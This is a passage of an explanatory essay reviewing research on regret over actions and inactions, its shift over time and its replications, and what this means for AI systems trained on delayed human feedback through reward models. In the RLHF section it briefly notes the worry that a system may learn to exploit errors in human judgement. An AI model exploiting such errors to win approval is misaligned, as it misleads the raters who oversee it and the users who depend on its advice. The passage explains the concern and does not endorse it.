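# Regret over actions and inactions across time, and what it means for AI systems that learn from follow-ups

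## What regret is and what counts as an action or an inaction

Regret is the unpleasant feeling of judging that things would have gone better if one had chosen differently. Economists and psychologists began studying it separately around 1980. In the mid-1990s, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec described a pattern that has become famous. When people consider recent mistakes, what they did tends to trouble them more than what they failed to do, but when they look back over many years, that gap shrinks or reverses. The pattern is real, but smaller and less uniform than its fame suggests. Some of the confusion about it arises because researchers have used both "regret" and "action" to mean more than one thing.

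The pattern matters for AI because developers train AI systems on people's judgements. If a person's judgement of a decision depends on when they are asked, the timing of the question affects what the system learns.

### Regret, disappointment and guilt

Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, set two conditions for regret. The person must have contributed to what happened, and must realise or imagine that another decision would have turned out better. Often they can only imagine it, because people rarely see the outcome of an option they did not choose. Somebody who turns down a flat never finds out what living there was like. Regret therefore takes some mental effort, and children develop it late. In one experiment that Zeelenberg and Pieters cite, seven-year-olds' feelings about an outcome were affected by what might have happened instead, but five-year-olds'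 feelings were not. In another study described in the paper, people rated regret the most intense of nine negative emotions and the second most frequent, after anxiety.

People can also regret how they made a decision. Somebody who drives home slightly drunk and arrives safely may still regret it the next morning. Zeelenberg and Pieters call this process regret. It doesn't quite fit the plain definition, since no other choice would have ended better.

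Disappointment also involves a comparison with something better, but without the sense that one's own choice was at fault. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reviews experiments in which a bad outcome came either from a person's own choice or from a random procedure. Participants ascribed more regret to people who had chosen and more disappointment to people who got the outcome by chance. People also remember the two emotions differently. Participants who recalled an intense regret gave an average rating of 7.1 out of 9 for wanting to kick themselves, against 5.2 among those who recalled a disappointment. Those who recalled a disappointment reported more powerlessness (7.1 against 5.8). Both groups dwelt about equally on the lost opportunity, so the two emotions overlap. The difference is clearer in what people do next. Among dissatisfied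 customers, regret went with switching to another provider, and disappointment went with complaining to the provider and telling others.

Guilt mostly depends on harm to someone else, while regret covers harm to oneself and to others alike. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, asked 50 people on a university campus to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor. In one version they trip over the shoes at night and break a foot, and in the other their mother does. On a scale from 0 to 10, average guilt was 5.3 when the foot was their own and 7.8 when it was their mother's, so people felt some guilt even when they hurt only themselves. Regret rose from 6.3 to 7.2, a difference too small to tell from chance in a sample of that size. Zhang, Zeelenberg and colleagues, in *The role of self-discrepancies in distinguishing regret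 from guilt*, ran two studies with 1,998 Chinese and American participants. People felt more regret over falling short of the person they would ideally like to be than over falling short of the person they ought to be.

### Regret now, regret remembered, regret foreseen

Experienced regret is the regret a person currently feels. Zeelenberg and a co-author induced it in the laboratory with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers whose offers were accepted then learned how much less they could have offered. Those who could have kept another 10 guilders felt more regret than those who could have kept another 2, and they made lower offers in the next round.

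Remembered regret is a report, made today, of the regret someone felt at an earlier time, such as the ratings of self-kicking above. It is easy to confuse with experienced regret about an old decision, since both involve looking back. A man of sixty who says "I was miserable about it for months" is remembering regret, but if he says "I wish I had gone", he is expressing regret he feels now. A loosely worded question can draw either answer.

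Anticipated regret is regret that a person expects to feel and takes into account before choosing. Zeelenberg and Pieters report that shoppers favoured well-known brands over generic ones more strongly when a researcher prompted them to consider the regret they might feel later. Psychologists disagree about whether anticipated regret is a feeling. The emotion researcher Nico Frijda thought it was merely a prediction of one, while Zeelenberg and Pieters count it as an emotion to the extent that the prospect affects how the person feels now. Regret theory, the economic account in which an option's value depends on what the rejected option would have given, assumes only that people choose as if they foresaw the feeling.

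Decision theorists and machine-learning researchers also use "regret" as a technical term for the difference between what a choice produced and what the best available choice would have produced. If a program earns 7 points where the best option would have earned 10, its regret is 3. This regret is a calculated number rather than a feeling. A drunk driver who gets home safely can feel regret the next morning even though the shortfall was zero.

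### Two senses of "action"

Action regret is regret over something one did, and inaction regret is regret over something one did not do (the older terms are regret of commission and regret of omission). Real decisions are harder to sort into these categories than it seems, because "action" has more than one meaning. Often it means doing something, such as vaccinating a child, rather than not doing it. In other studies it means changing course rather than keeping to the status quo. The experiment that started this research, in which one investor loses money after switching shares and another loses the same amount after keeping his, uses the second meaning.

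The two senses usually coincide, because changing things takes effort and leaving them as they are does not. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) include both when they describe the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision".

People sometimes have to act to keep things as they are, however. *Status-quo and omission biases*, by Ritov and Baron, uses scenarios in which a change goes ahead unless somebody acts to stop it. In one, an investment manager plans to move an investor's money to a different company unless the investor objects. An investor who objects has acted but keeps the same shares, while one who stays silent has done nothing but ends up with different shares. Both then lose money. Participants expected the investor who objected to feel more regret, so in this case acting affected expected regret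 more than changing the status quo did.

Even specialists can label the same case differently. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, retell this case and classify the objector under inaction because he did not switch, while Ritov and Baron treat him as the one who acted. A researcher who pooled studies by their labels alone could count the same man under both action and inaction.

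How much each sense contributes is less settled. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, report that in their earlier work people preferred to give up the status quo when keeping it required action, and showed no preference for it when both options required action. When both options led to something new, people still tended to prefer the one that involved doing nothing. These results suggest that whether a person acts matters most. But Schweitzer found a preference for the status quo even when doing nothing wasn't an option, and Baron and Ritov's 1994 experiments also found a separate preference of that kind. Changing course therefore seems to have some effect of its own.

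Defaults further complicate the distinction between actions and inactions, because a person's status can change when she does nothing. Suppose someone who is not on the organ donor register receives a form that will enrol her unless she opts out. If she ignores it, she follows the default and becomes a registered donor.

### A job, a chatbot and three follow-ups

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job. The chatbot gives its advice, and she then leaves or stays. The company behind the chatbot sends her a follow-up the next day, another after six months, and another after ten years. Each time, it asks whether she made the right decision and whether she regrets it. The time between the decision and the follow-up is the delay.

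Whether leaving or staying counts as the action depends on the details of her situation. Leaving appears to be the action, in both senses, and staying the inaction. But if her contract ends in June and she has to sign a form to renew it, staying requires her to act, and she leaves if she does nothing. The labels also become less clear over time. Six months after she leaves, the new job is her status quo. And ten years of staying is hardly one inaction, since she could have left in any of those years. If she then says she regrets staying, she may be thinking of every later chance she passed up, while the chatbot's advice concerned only the first.

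In an experiment close to this case, *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) gave 336 working adults in southern Italy a story about an executive whose company offers a well-paid two-year post running a branch abroad. The executive stays, and a colleague takes the post and is very happy there. In some versions the executive chooses to stay, and in others an accident prevents the move. Staying leads to either a promotion or a shrinking role in the company, and the executive looks back after either a few days or a year. Participants rated how much regret the executive would feel, from 1 to 9.

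When the executive had chosen freely, regret ratings were lower if things went well (4.8 after a few days and 5.9 after a year) than if they went badly (7.4 and 7.6). When the accident had forced the decision, regret was high whatever the outcome, between 6.5 and 7.9 across the four versions. Matarazzo and colleagues conclude that regret does not require a free choice, contrary to the view of Zeelenberg and Pieters.

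There are reasons to be cautious about this. The readers were guessing at the feelings of an invented person, and they were rating the Italian word *rimpianto*, which at least one dictionary ties mainly to things left undone. Their ratings of disappointment were also almost the same as their ratings of regret in most versions of the story, so they may not have been distinguishing between the two emotions at all. That last possibility matters more for the chatbot company than the theoretical dispute does. If ordinary people use "regret" for any painful thought about what might have been, a woman who stayed because her father fell ill can truthfully say she regrets staying without complaining about her decision or the advice.

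### How an AI system learns from people's judgements

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. For a task like giving good advice, nobody knows how to write a formula for that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative, widely adopted for language models, in which people judge the program's behaviour and developers work out the reward from those judgements.

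It starts with labels, which are human judgements that the developer records as training data. A label can be a rating, but for systems that write text it is usually a choice between two answers. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a very limited way for people to express themselves, and note that it is now so common that many equate learning from feedback with learning from such preferences. In the job example, a rater might see one reply urging the woman to resign and another urging her to wait, and click on the one they think is better.

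The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. In the standard version, the difference between two scores represents the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the share of people who pick one answer divided by the share who pick the other. If 75 of 100 raters prefer the reply that says to wait, the log-odds are ln(75/25), or about 1.1, so the reward model should score that reply about 1.1 points above the other. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Either way, the chatbot is shaped by what the raters favoured, including what they favoured by mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

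Raters usually read both replies and choose one right away, before anyone has resigned or stayed. The label therefore records how good the advice looks before it has had any consequences.

Fast feedback is convenient, but the method does not depend on it. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on set-ups in which the system does not have to wait for the human, and a reward model can be trained on a judgement whenever it arrives. The woman's answer after six months could go into the training data in much the same form as a click in the first minute, but she would be judging something different. The rater in the first minute compares two pieces of text with both in view. After six months, the woman is judging one piece of advice together with everything that followed, and she can only imagine how things would have gone in the job she gave up or never took.

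## Why a bad outcome hurts more when it follows an action

The woman's regret in the job example depends partly on how easily she can imagine having chosen differently. This is usually easier for people who acted than for people who did nothing. As a result, people regret the same bad outcome more when it follows an action than when it follows an inaction, which psychologists call the action effect.

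### Two investors

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first demonstrated the effect in 1982 with a short story. Paul owns shares in company A. He thinks about switching to company B, decides against it, and learns that he would be $1,200 better off if he had switched. George owns shares in company B, switches to company A, and learns that he would be $1,200 better off if he had stayed. Both men now own shares in company A and have missed out on $1,200. Kahneman and Miller (1986) report in *Norm Theory* that 92% of 138 respondents expected George to feel more regret, and 8% chose Paul.

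That result doesn't show how large the effect is, because respondents had to pick one of the two men. Somebody who thinks George would feel slightly worse gives the same answer as somebody who thinks he would feel much worse. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor’s Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, instead gave Iranian participants a five-point scale, on which 3 meant that both characters felt the same and 4 meant that the one who acted felt slightly more. The average was 3.5 across four stories in which one person switches and another stays, including the one about the shares, with both happy and unhappy endings. So people largely agree on who feels worse, but they think the difference is modest.

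Janet Landman repeated the test in 1987 with stories about a holiday, a job and a course of study, and added versions with happy endings. Readers expected the person who had acted to feel worse than the person who had not when things went badly, and happier when things went well. The gap was larger for regret than for joy in the job and education stories, but about equal in the holiday story. Sepehrinia and colleagues think this is because people imagine what else could have happened without prompting after a bad outcome but seldom do so after a good one, and only the holiday story spelled out the alternative.

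### Norm theory

Kahneman and Miller explain the action effect with norm theory, an account of how people decide, after the fact, whether an event was normal. They argue that people compare an event with alternatives it brings to mind, some remembered and some invented on the spot, as well as with what they expected beforehand. The event feels abnormal if very different alternatives come to mind easily.

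In one study, respondents read about two men who share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One man's flight left on time. The other's was late and took off five minutes before they arrived. Both men expected to miss their flights and both did, but 96% of respondents thought the second man would be more upset. He only has to imagine arriving five minutes earlier to catch his flight, while the first man has to imagine arriving half an hour earlier.

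When people undo an event in their minds, they mostly change its unusual features. In another of the stories, a Mr Jones dies when a truck runs a red light and hits his car. Some readers learned that he had left work early and driven home by his regular route. Others learned that he had left at the regular time but taken the shore road to enjoy the view. Kahneman and Tversky asked them to complete the thought "If only...". Over 80% of the answers that mentioned the time or the route put the unusual feature back to normal. Few readers who learned that he drove his regular route wished he had taken the shore road, although that would have saved him too.

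According to the theory, these imagined alternatives affect emotion, so the more abnormal the cause of a misfortune, the stronger the feeling about it. Of 92 respondents, 82% thought a driver would be more upset about an accident on a road he takes only for a change of scenery than about one on his usual road. In a similar story, two men each pick up a hitch-hiker who robs them, and 88% of respondents expected more regret from the man who almost never gives lifts. Yet 77% expected other people to criticise the man who gives lifts all the time, so regret is not simply the blame a person expects from others. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) describes how researchers repeated three of these classic experiments on exceptional and routine behaviour with 684 participants. They preregistered the work, meaning they fixed their plans before collecting data, and found the original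 result again.

To extend their account from unusual behaviour to actions, Kahneman and Miller suggest that it is usually easier to imagine not doing something one did than doing something one didn't do. George only has to imagine keeping his shares, whereas Paul has to imagine making a switch he never made. Their explanation of the action effect depends on this assumption, which in 1986 was mostly an intuition. The story of the investors can't test it, because George's choice is both the action and the less usual thing to do. Separating the two requires cases in which doing nothing is the unusual choice.

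### When doing nothing is the odd choice

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, told Dutch students about two football coaches. One fields three new players for Sunday's match and the other leaves his team unchanged. Both teams lose 3–0. Some students also read that both teams had won their previous match 4–0, others read that both had lost it 4–0, and the rest read nothing about it.

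Across three experiments, 130 people read each version of this story. When they were told nothing about the previous match, 78% thought the coach who changed his team would feel more regret. After a win, 91% thought so. After a defeat, only 31% did, and most people expected more regret from the coach who had done nothing. Zeelenberg and colleagues named this the inaction effect. The coaches' choices and Sunday's result were the same in all three versions, so the differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that acting hurts in itself.

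A defeat might have this effect because it puts readers in a gloomy mood or because it gives the coach a reason to act. To test this, Zeelenberg and colleagues wrote a version about amateur teams in a tournament. When the amateurs had lost their previous match to another amateur team, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who kept his team unchanged. When they had lost to one of the country's top professional teams, a result from which a coach can learn very little about his players, only 27 of 50 did. The effect therefore seems to depend on the coach having a reason to act.

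Zeelenberg and colleagues believe that normality affects regret through responsibility, because people feel more at fault for a bad result when the choice that led to it is hard to defend. Their data mostly support this. When the team had lost its earlier match, students rated the passive coach's responsibility for the new loss at 5.2 out of 7 and the active coach's at 3.2, and these differences statistically accounted for the earlier result's effect on regret. Responsibility explains the action effect less well when there is no earlier result. Students who read nothing about an earlier match held both coaches equally responsible, at 4.0, but still expected somewhat more regret from the active one (4.9 against 4.0, a borderline result with 25 people). In a later experiment that made students name one coach as more responsible, 38 of 50 named the active one, so the question isn't settled.

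In the last of the four experiments, the answer depended on which emotion the question named. After a defeat, 32 of 50 students expected the passive coach to feel more regret, but 37 of 50 expected the active coach to feel more disappointment, presumably because bringing in new players had raised his hopes. Landman had asked her readers who would "feel worse", which could mean either emotion, so some of the early evidence for the action effect may be about unhappiness in general rather than regret specifically.

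What counts as normal also depends on the people around the decision-maker. In *Norm theory and the action-effect*, Feldman and Albarracín turned Paul and George into stock traders and varied the firm they work for. In the first experiment, with 76 American participants, 88% expected more regret from George, who switched, when the firm valued caution, compared with 72% when the story didn't describe the firm's attitude and 56% when the firm valued initiative. In a second experiment, with 154 people, the story described the habits of the traders' colleagues, and the corresponding figures were 87%, 71% and 48%. This experiment also provided some of the evidence that Kahneman and Miller had lacked. When the story mentioned no norm, 69% of participants thought staying was the more usual choice.

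A norm in favour of action clearly weakens the action effect, and in two of Feldman and Albarracín's experiments it came close to cancelling it. They describe the effect as reversed in both, which is too strong. In one, the figure was 48%, which is about an even split. In the other, participants imagined living in a society that values action and rated how much they would regret either switching or not switching an investment. Regret was slightly lower for switching, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = .098).

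Feldman and Albarracín's fourth experiment tested whether people expect more regret from those who defy a norm because others might punish them or think badly of them. The 329 participants read that Paul and George were cousins whose investment decisions stayed private, so the family would only ever learn the results. Expected regret still differed by about three-quarters of a point on a six-point scale between a family that values action and one that values inaction. The norms did not change how well justified participants found either decision. This is some evidence against a rival explanation, decision justification theory, on which people regret choices they cannot justify.

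*What is normal?* (Feldman, 2019) distinguishes three meanings of "normal": what a person usually does, what the situation calls for, and what people in that society generally do. Feldman told 403 Americans about two football coaches and varied all three. Each weakened the action effect, but reversing it completely took several together. When the coaches lived in a society that values action, had always liked to change their line-ups and had just lost 4–0, the average answer was 2.1 on a scale from 1 (definitely the coach who did nothing feels more regret) to 6 (definitely the coach who acted), where 3.5 is neutral.

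This explanation has two problems. First, the stories contain strong hints about what is normal, and in some of Feldman's experiments the regret question began with a reminder of the norms, so some participants may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Second, the three kinds of normality hardly affected joy, and norm theory doesn't explain why abnormal causes should intensify bad feelings but not good ones.

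Still, the general point holds, and it matters to anyone collecting verdicts on decisions. Leaving a job after two years is routine in some trades and shocking in others. If the woman's move goes badly, her regret the next day will partly reflect which kind of trade she works in, and that part won't help the chatbot company judge whether the advice was good. Her regret will also depend on her own habits. In *Action orientation consistency and feelings of regret*, participants made realistic choices to act or not to act. Among people who generally tended to act, those who chose not to felt more regret than those who did. People with the opposite disposition felt a lot of regret either way.

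### Doing something or changing something

George's switch involves both doing something and changing course. Sepehrinia and colleagues tried to find out which of these produces the regret. In half of their stories, the characters already own shares, have a job, are taking a course or are going to a particular party during the Covid pandemic, and the action is to switch to a different one. In the other half, they have no such commitment, and the action is to buy shares, accept a job, sign up for a course or go to a party.

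Participants expected clearly more regret from the person who switched than from the one who stayed. Their average answer was 0.58 standard deviations above the point that meant "the same" (a standard deviation measures how much the answers vary). When the characters began with nothing, the average was only 0.16 above that point, too small to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, these results mean that people regret changing course, and that merely acting adds little regret.

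But the groups behind these figures had only 37 and 43 people in them. The difference between switching and starting also appeared only in the stories about jobs and courses, not in those about shares and parties, even though the action effect was first found in a story about shares. When the characters had no job to begin with, the average for regret and joy together was 2.8, slightly on the side of the person who turned the job down. That would fit norm theory if refusing work is unusual where work is scarce, as Sepehrinia and colleagues say it has been in Iran. The design also doesn't quite separate acting from changing, because a man who owns no shares and buys some has changed something too. The experiment compares going back on an earlier choice with making a first one, and the stories don't make clear whether the characters chose their starting position.

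*Decision avoidance and post decision regret*, a meta-analysis that statistically combines 59 estimates from 13 papers, supports the same conclusion. It covers five ways of avoiding a decision, including keeping the status quo, not acting, and leaving the choice to somebody else. Only keeping the status quo reliably reduced regret.

Ritov and Baron's investor, who had to object in order to keep his shares, is evidence against this, because in his case acting did affect regret. Norm theory can still explain the result if objecting to a fund manager is unusual, which is plausible. But with assumptions like this, the theory can easily fit any result unless researchers find out what people consider normal before asking about regret.

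### When everybody acts

Most participants in the studies described so far were guessing how invented people would feel. Zeelenberg and colleagues concede that this limits what their experiments can show about real regret. They note that when people recalled their own regrets from the past week, they mentioned actions and inactions equally often. Their explanation is that people know the reasons for their own decisions, while the stories give no reasons for the coaches' and investors' decisions.

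In 2026, psychologists at Stanford University ran experiments in which people rated their regret over their own losing bets. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues asked participants to choose repeatedly from 36 options. The first study had 52 participants, who bet one cent at a time on a number in a roulette-style game, and the second had 98, who played a longer version. The third had 48, who chose which block to mine for emeralds in a game modelled on *Minecraft*. After each loss, participants rated two regrets from 0 to 100. For example, someone who bet on 25 when 9 won rated how much they regretted choosing 25 and how much they regretted not choosing 9.

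People felt more regret about not choosing the winner than about the choice they made, by about 16 points in the first study, 11 in the second and 8 in the third. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple action effect, since everyone had acted on every round.

Petrova and colleagues also varied which options people had in mind when they chose. On some rounds a banner listed "hot" numbers. When a hot number the participant hadn't picked won, both kinds of regret were higher than on rounds without a banner, by about 4 points in the second study. The difference was about 6 points in the first study, but that study had so few rounds that the plausible range ran from just below zero to nearly 12. Longer lists of hot numbers produced less regret, perhaps because each number got a smaller share of the participant's attention. In the mining game, people drew up their own shortlist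 on some rounds, and regret was about 7 points higher than when they picked a block straight away. The shortlist raised regret at missing the winner more than regret at the choice made. It had no effect on the chance of finding an emerald.

A hot number is also a kind of tip, so some of the extra regret in the first two studies may come from having ignored good advice. This objection applies less to the mining game, because the participants wrote the shortlists themselves.

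The case against action itself as a cause of greater regret is easy to overstate. In a game like this, players should regret missing the winning number more than choosing the losing one. If the player who bet on 25 could switch to another number at random, she would still lose 34 times out of 35, but if she could switch to 9, she would win every time. Only the question about not betting on 9 includes an alternative that is certain to be better. Paul and George each had just two options, so undoing their choice meant making the other one. Petrova and colleagues also had no group that declined to bet, so they cannot say whether people who act feel worse than people who don't. They acknowledge that asking both questions after every loss may have changed the answers.

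The experiments do undermine the idea that a decision is either an action or an inaction, and that people's regret follows from which one it is. The players had made a single choice and could regret it as either. Petrova and colleagues point out that the same is true of the investors. Paul could say that he actively chose to stay with company A, and George could say that he failed to hold on to what he had. The story presented George as the one who acted. On this reading, the 92% is still evidence of what most readers of that story think, but it reflects which alternative the story brings to mind, and acting is only one of the things that can bring an alternative to mind.

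The chatbot company therefore has to word its follow-up question carefully. Suppose the woman had three job offers, took one and was unhappy there, while one of the firms she turned down has since done very well. She will probably report more regret if the chatbot company asks whether she regrets turning down that firm than if it asks whether she regrets taking the job she chose.

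## How the balance shifts from actions to inactions with time

People who read about investors and football coaches mostly expect the person who acted to feel worse. But when Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, asked people about their own biggest regrets in telephone surveys, questionnaires and interviews, people tended to name things they had failed to do. Gilovich and Medvec proposed that the results differ because actions cause more pain in the short term, while people regret inactions more in the long run.

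### Three claims about time

This idea has three versions of increasing strength. The mildest, the temporal pattern, is that the further back people look, the fewer of them are troubled most by something they did. A stronger version, the crossover, is that most people are troubled more by actions in the short term and by inactions in the long term. The strongest is that inaction dominates lifetime regret. Popular accounts usually describe this version. *Regrets caused by action vs inaction* (2013), a blog post, quotes a line credited to Mark Twain that we regret the things we don't do more than the things we do.

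Suppose researchers ask people which troubles them more, their worst action or their worst inaction. If 60% choose the action when they think about the past week and 52% when they think about their whole lives, the balance has shifted, but most still choose the action. If the figures are 55% and 45%, there is also a crossover, because most people now choose the inaction when they think about their whole lives. Inaction dominates only if the lifetime figure is very low, say 20%.

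A crossover can be a smaller change than a shift that stops short of one. If the action's share falls from 51% to 49%, that is a crossover, but it is a much smaller change than a fall from 90% to 55%. Log-odds are a convenient way to measure the size of the change. A 60–40 split in favour of the action has log-odds of ln(60/40), or 0.41, and a 52–48 split has log-odds of 0.08, so moving from the first to the second is a shift of 0.33. An even split has log-odds of zero, so the log-odds go from positive to negative in a crossover.

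### The 1994 studies

Three-quarters of the people in Gilovich and Medvec's telephone survey (Study 1) named something they hadn't done as their biggest regret. The sample was 60 adults, according to The Artful Parent, a website for parents. The result supports the claim that lifetime regrets are mostly about inaction, but it can't show that the balance shifts with time, because participants weren't asked about regrets from the past week.

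In Studies 3 and 4, participants read stories about two characters, one who had changed course and one who had left things as they were, and judged which would feel more regret, first in the short term and then in the long run. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021), a thesis that repeats four of the five studies, reports both the original and replication results with a statistic called V.

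V measures how far a set of answers departs from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question with two answers, V equals the gap between the two shares. If 17 of 32 people choose the action and 15 the inaction, the shares are 53% and 47%, and V is 0.06. A V of 0.50 means a split of 75 to 25. V is the same whichever answer is more common.

In Study 3, V was 0.53 for the short term and 0.28 for the long term, so about 76% of readers expected more short-term regret from the character who had changed course, and about 64% expected more long-term regret from the one who hadn't. Study 4 gave almost the same values, 0.53 and 0.24. These results show a clear crossover, but only in people's beliefs about regret. The readers were predicting how strangers would feel years later, and they may share the popular view that missed chances haunt people.

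Only Study 5 compared the same people's regrets from two periods, as described in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023). The researchers approached 32 adults at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York. Each person thought of their biggest action regret and biggest inaction regret from the past week, without having to reveal them, and said which they regretted more. They also did this for their whole lives, either before or after the question about the past week. For the past week, 17 of the 32 (53%) chose the action, compared with 5 (16%) for their whole lives.

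Among Gilovich and Medvec's participants, the log-odds of regretting an action more than an inaction fell from 0.13 for the past week to −1.69 for their whole lives, a large shift toward inaction. The evidence for a crossover is much weaker, because the past-week split would have been exactly even if one more person had chosen the inaction. So the well-known claim that actions hurt more at first and inactions hurt more later depends, for its first half, on stories about invented people.

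### The online replication

Yeung and Gilad Feldman, whose experiments on norms the previous section described, published the replication in 2022. They preregistered it and recruited 1,017 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They kept 988 after exclusions.

The crossover in the story studies held up, at roughly half the strength. In Study 3, V for the short term fell from 0.53 to 0.23, so about 62% of readers, instead of 76%, expected more regret from the character who had changed course. For the long term, V fell from 0.28 to 0.15, with about 58% expecting more regret from the character who had stayed put. In Study 4, V fell from 0.53 to 0.24 for the short term and from 0.24 to 0.10 for the long term. The result of the survey of biggest regrets also held up, but V halved from 0.50 to 0.25. Just under two-thirds of people named an inaction, which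 is still a solid majority, though "dominates" now seems a strong word.

Study 5 did not hold up. When people compared their own regrets, V was 0.05 for the short term and 0.04 for the long term, so both splits were close to even and Yeung found no sign of a shift. (The corresponding lifetime figure for the original is 0.56 in the thesis, although 27 people out of 32 works out at 0.69. On either figure, the original is far from the replication.)

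Yeung suggests that the meaning of "action" may be responsible. In the stories, the action is a change of course, while in Study 5 it is anything a person did. Sepehrinia and colleagues later took up this suggestion and found that switching causes more regret than starting something new, which fits it. But it only explains why Study 5 came out differently from the story studies. It doesn't explain why Study 5 differed from the Ithaca study, where people also chose between something they did and something they didn't do, and their answers shifted dramatically.

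The original result was more likely exaggerated by chance, as surprising results from 32 people often are. A small true shift would still be consistent with the replication of Study 5, where the plausible range for V runs up to 0.13 in each period, a split of roughly 57 to 43.

Participants in the replication held the character who acted more responsible than the one who didn't, in both the short and the long term. But they expected the greater regret to shift over time from the one who acted to the one who didn't, so responsibility alone can't explain the shift they expected.

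FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a database of replications, fairly describes the outcome as "mixed" but leaves out how the results differed by type of study. The replication supported the studies in which people predict how regret will change, but not the study in which they compare their own regrets.

### 2,600 cards on a museum wall

Richardson and Gilovich chose Study 5 for a much larger test because it was the one that had failed. They collected answers from July 2021 to July 2022 through an exhibit at Mindworks, a museum of psychology in Chicago. Visitors received either a blue card for their biggest regrets from the last few days or a red card for their biggest regrets in their life so far. They wrote down something they did and something they did not do, then hung the card on one of two pegs to show which they regretted more. Staff cleared the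 pegs every day, so visitors saw only a few other people's answers. Richardson and Gilovich left out 161 cards that were not labelled with the peg they came from, and analysed the remaining 2,600.

Of the visitors who thought about the last few days, 58% were more troubled by the action, compared with 51% of those who thought about their whole lives. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the balance shifts only from a modest majority for actions to a nearly even split, not to a majority for inactions. The log-odds of being more troubled by the action fall from 0.32 to 0.05, a shift of about 0.27. The shift in Ithaca was 1.81, almost seven times as large.

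In Ithaca, people were evenly divided about the past week and overwhelmingly chose inactions for their whole lives. In Chicago, they mostly chose actions for the last few days and were evenly divided about their whole lives. Richardson and Gilovich acknowledge the difference and call their study a partial replication, but still conclude that the data support the central claim of 1994. That is true if the claim is only that regret shifts toward inactions with time, and not that it crosses over from mostly actions to mostly inactions.

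The lifetime figure for inactions was 84% in Ithaca but 49% in Chicago. Richardson and Gilovich speculate that children lowered the Chicago figure. Mindworks is a family museum where parents push their children to take part, and a twelve-year-old's "life to this point" has left little time for missed chances to build up.

Age could well account for some of the gap. But the online replication gave the same choice to Mechanical Turk workers instead of museum families, and their lifetime answers were also close to an even split. In surveys that ask adults to name a regret, with average ages between about 30 and 50, about 54% to 56% of old regrets are inactions. If the museum sample had excluded children, the figure might have risen from 49% to the mid-fifties, but it seems very unlikely to have reached 84%.

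Richardson and Gilovich also point out that data from an exhibit are noisy. Visitors read the instructions themselves, some of them in company, and some surely answered carelessly. Careless answers would pull both figures towards 50%, so the true shift may be somewhat larger than 0.27. The design may matter too, because each museum visitor answered for only one period, whereas each person in Ithaca answered for both in a row and may have felt some pressure to give two different answers.

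### Surveys of people's own regrets

Bonnefon and Zhang (2007), in *The Intensity of Recent and Distant Life Regrets*, asked 957 French adults to think of something they regretted and say whether it had happened more or less than a year ago, then sorted the answers into actions and inactions. Inactions made up 56% of the older regrets and 48% of the newer ones, a log-odds shift of 0.29. This is very close to the museum's 0.27, even though the method was quite different.

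The French figures do cross over, with actions falling from 52% of recent regrets to 44% of older ones, but the 52% comes from only 191 people and is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The shift itself is also less certain than in the museum. Bonnefon and Zhang used a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction, and the result was narrowly significant but would have narrowly missed significance in a two-tailed test. They admit that the one-year boundary is arbitrary and that earlier studies usually defined "recent" in weeks. Some of the regrets they classed as recent were many months old, which probably made the two groups more alike.

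*Romantic regrets* (Kellogg School of Management, 2011) summarises a telephone survey of 370 American adults by Mike Morrison and Neal Roese. Each person described one regret in detail, including when it happened and whether it was over an action or an inaction. The participants were 19 to 103 years old, according to TIME's *Survey*. Vaughan Bell, quoted in *Regrets caused by action vs inaction*, reports that the two kinds of regret were equally common at every age. This is evidence against the claim that inaction dominates, and counts somewhat against the museum's explanation by age.

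Morrison and Roese found that people who regretted not acting tended to hold on to the regret for longer, according to Medical Xpress. Since the researchers spoke to each person only once and asked for the date of the event, this presumably means that the inactions people named happened longer ago. If so, inactions made up a larger share of older regrets, which matches the shift from actions to inactions over time.

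Bell also notes that the same regret can be phrased either way, as "if only I had not dropped out of school" or "if only I had stayed in school". A change in the share of regrets about inactions might therefore partly reflect a change in how people talk about old decisions. People in this survey who reported regretting an action tended to feel the regret more strongly than those who reported regretting an inaction.

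Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets*, wrote to 3,000 people from New Zealand's electoral roll and analysed the answers of 500 who described the greatest regret of their lives. Their average age was 47, and the regretted events had happened 21.8 years earlier on average. Two coders who didn't know the purpose of the research sorted the regrets into actions and inactions. Inactions made up 54%, a slim majority even after an average of two decades.

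The larger American Regret Project (2022), a survey by the writer Daniel Pink, produced the highest share of inaction regrets among these surveys. When asked whether their regret mostly involved something they did or something they didn't do, 57% of respondents chose inaction, 36% chose action and 7% were unsure. Without the unsure, the share choosing inaction is 61%, close to the figure in the online replication of Study 1.

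### How many people or how much regret

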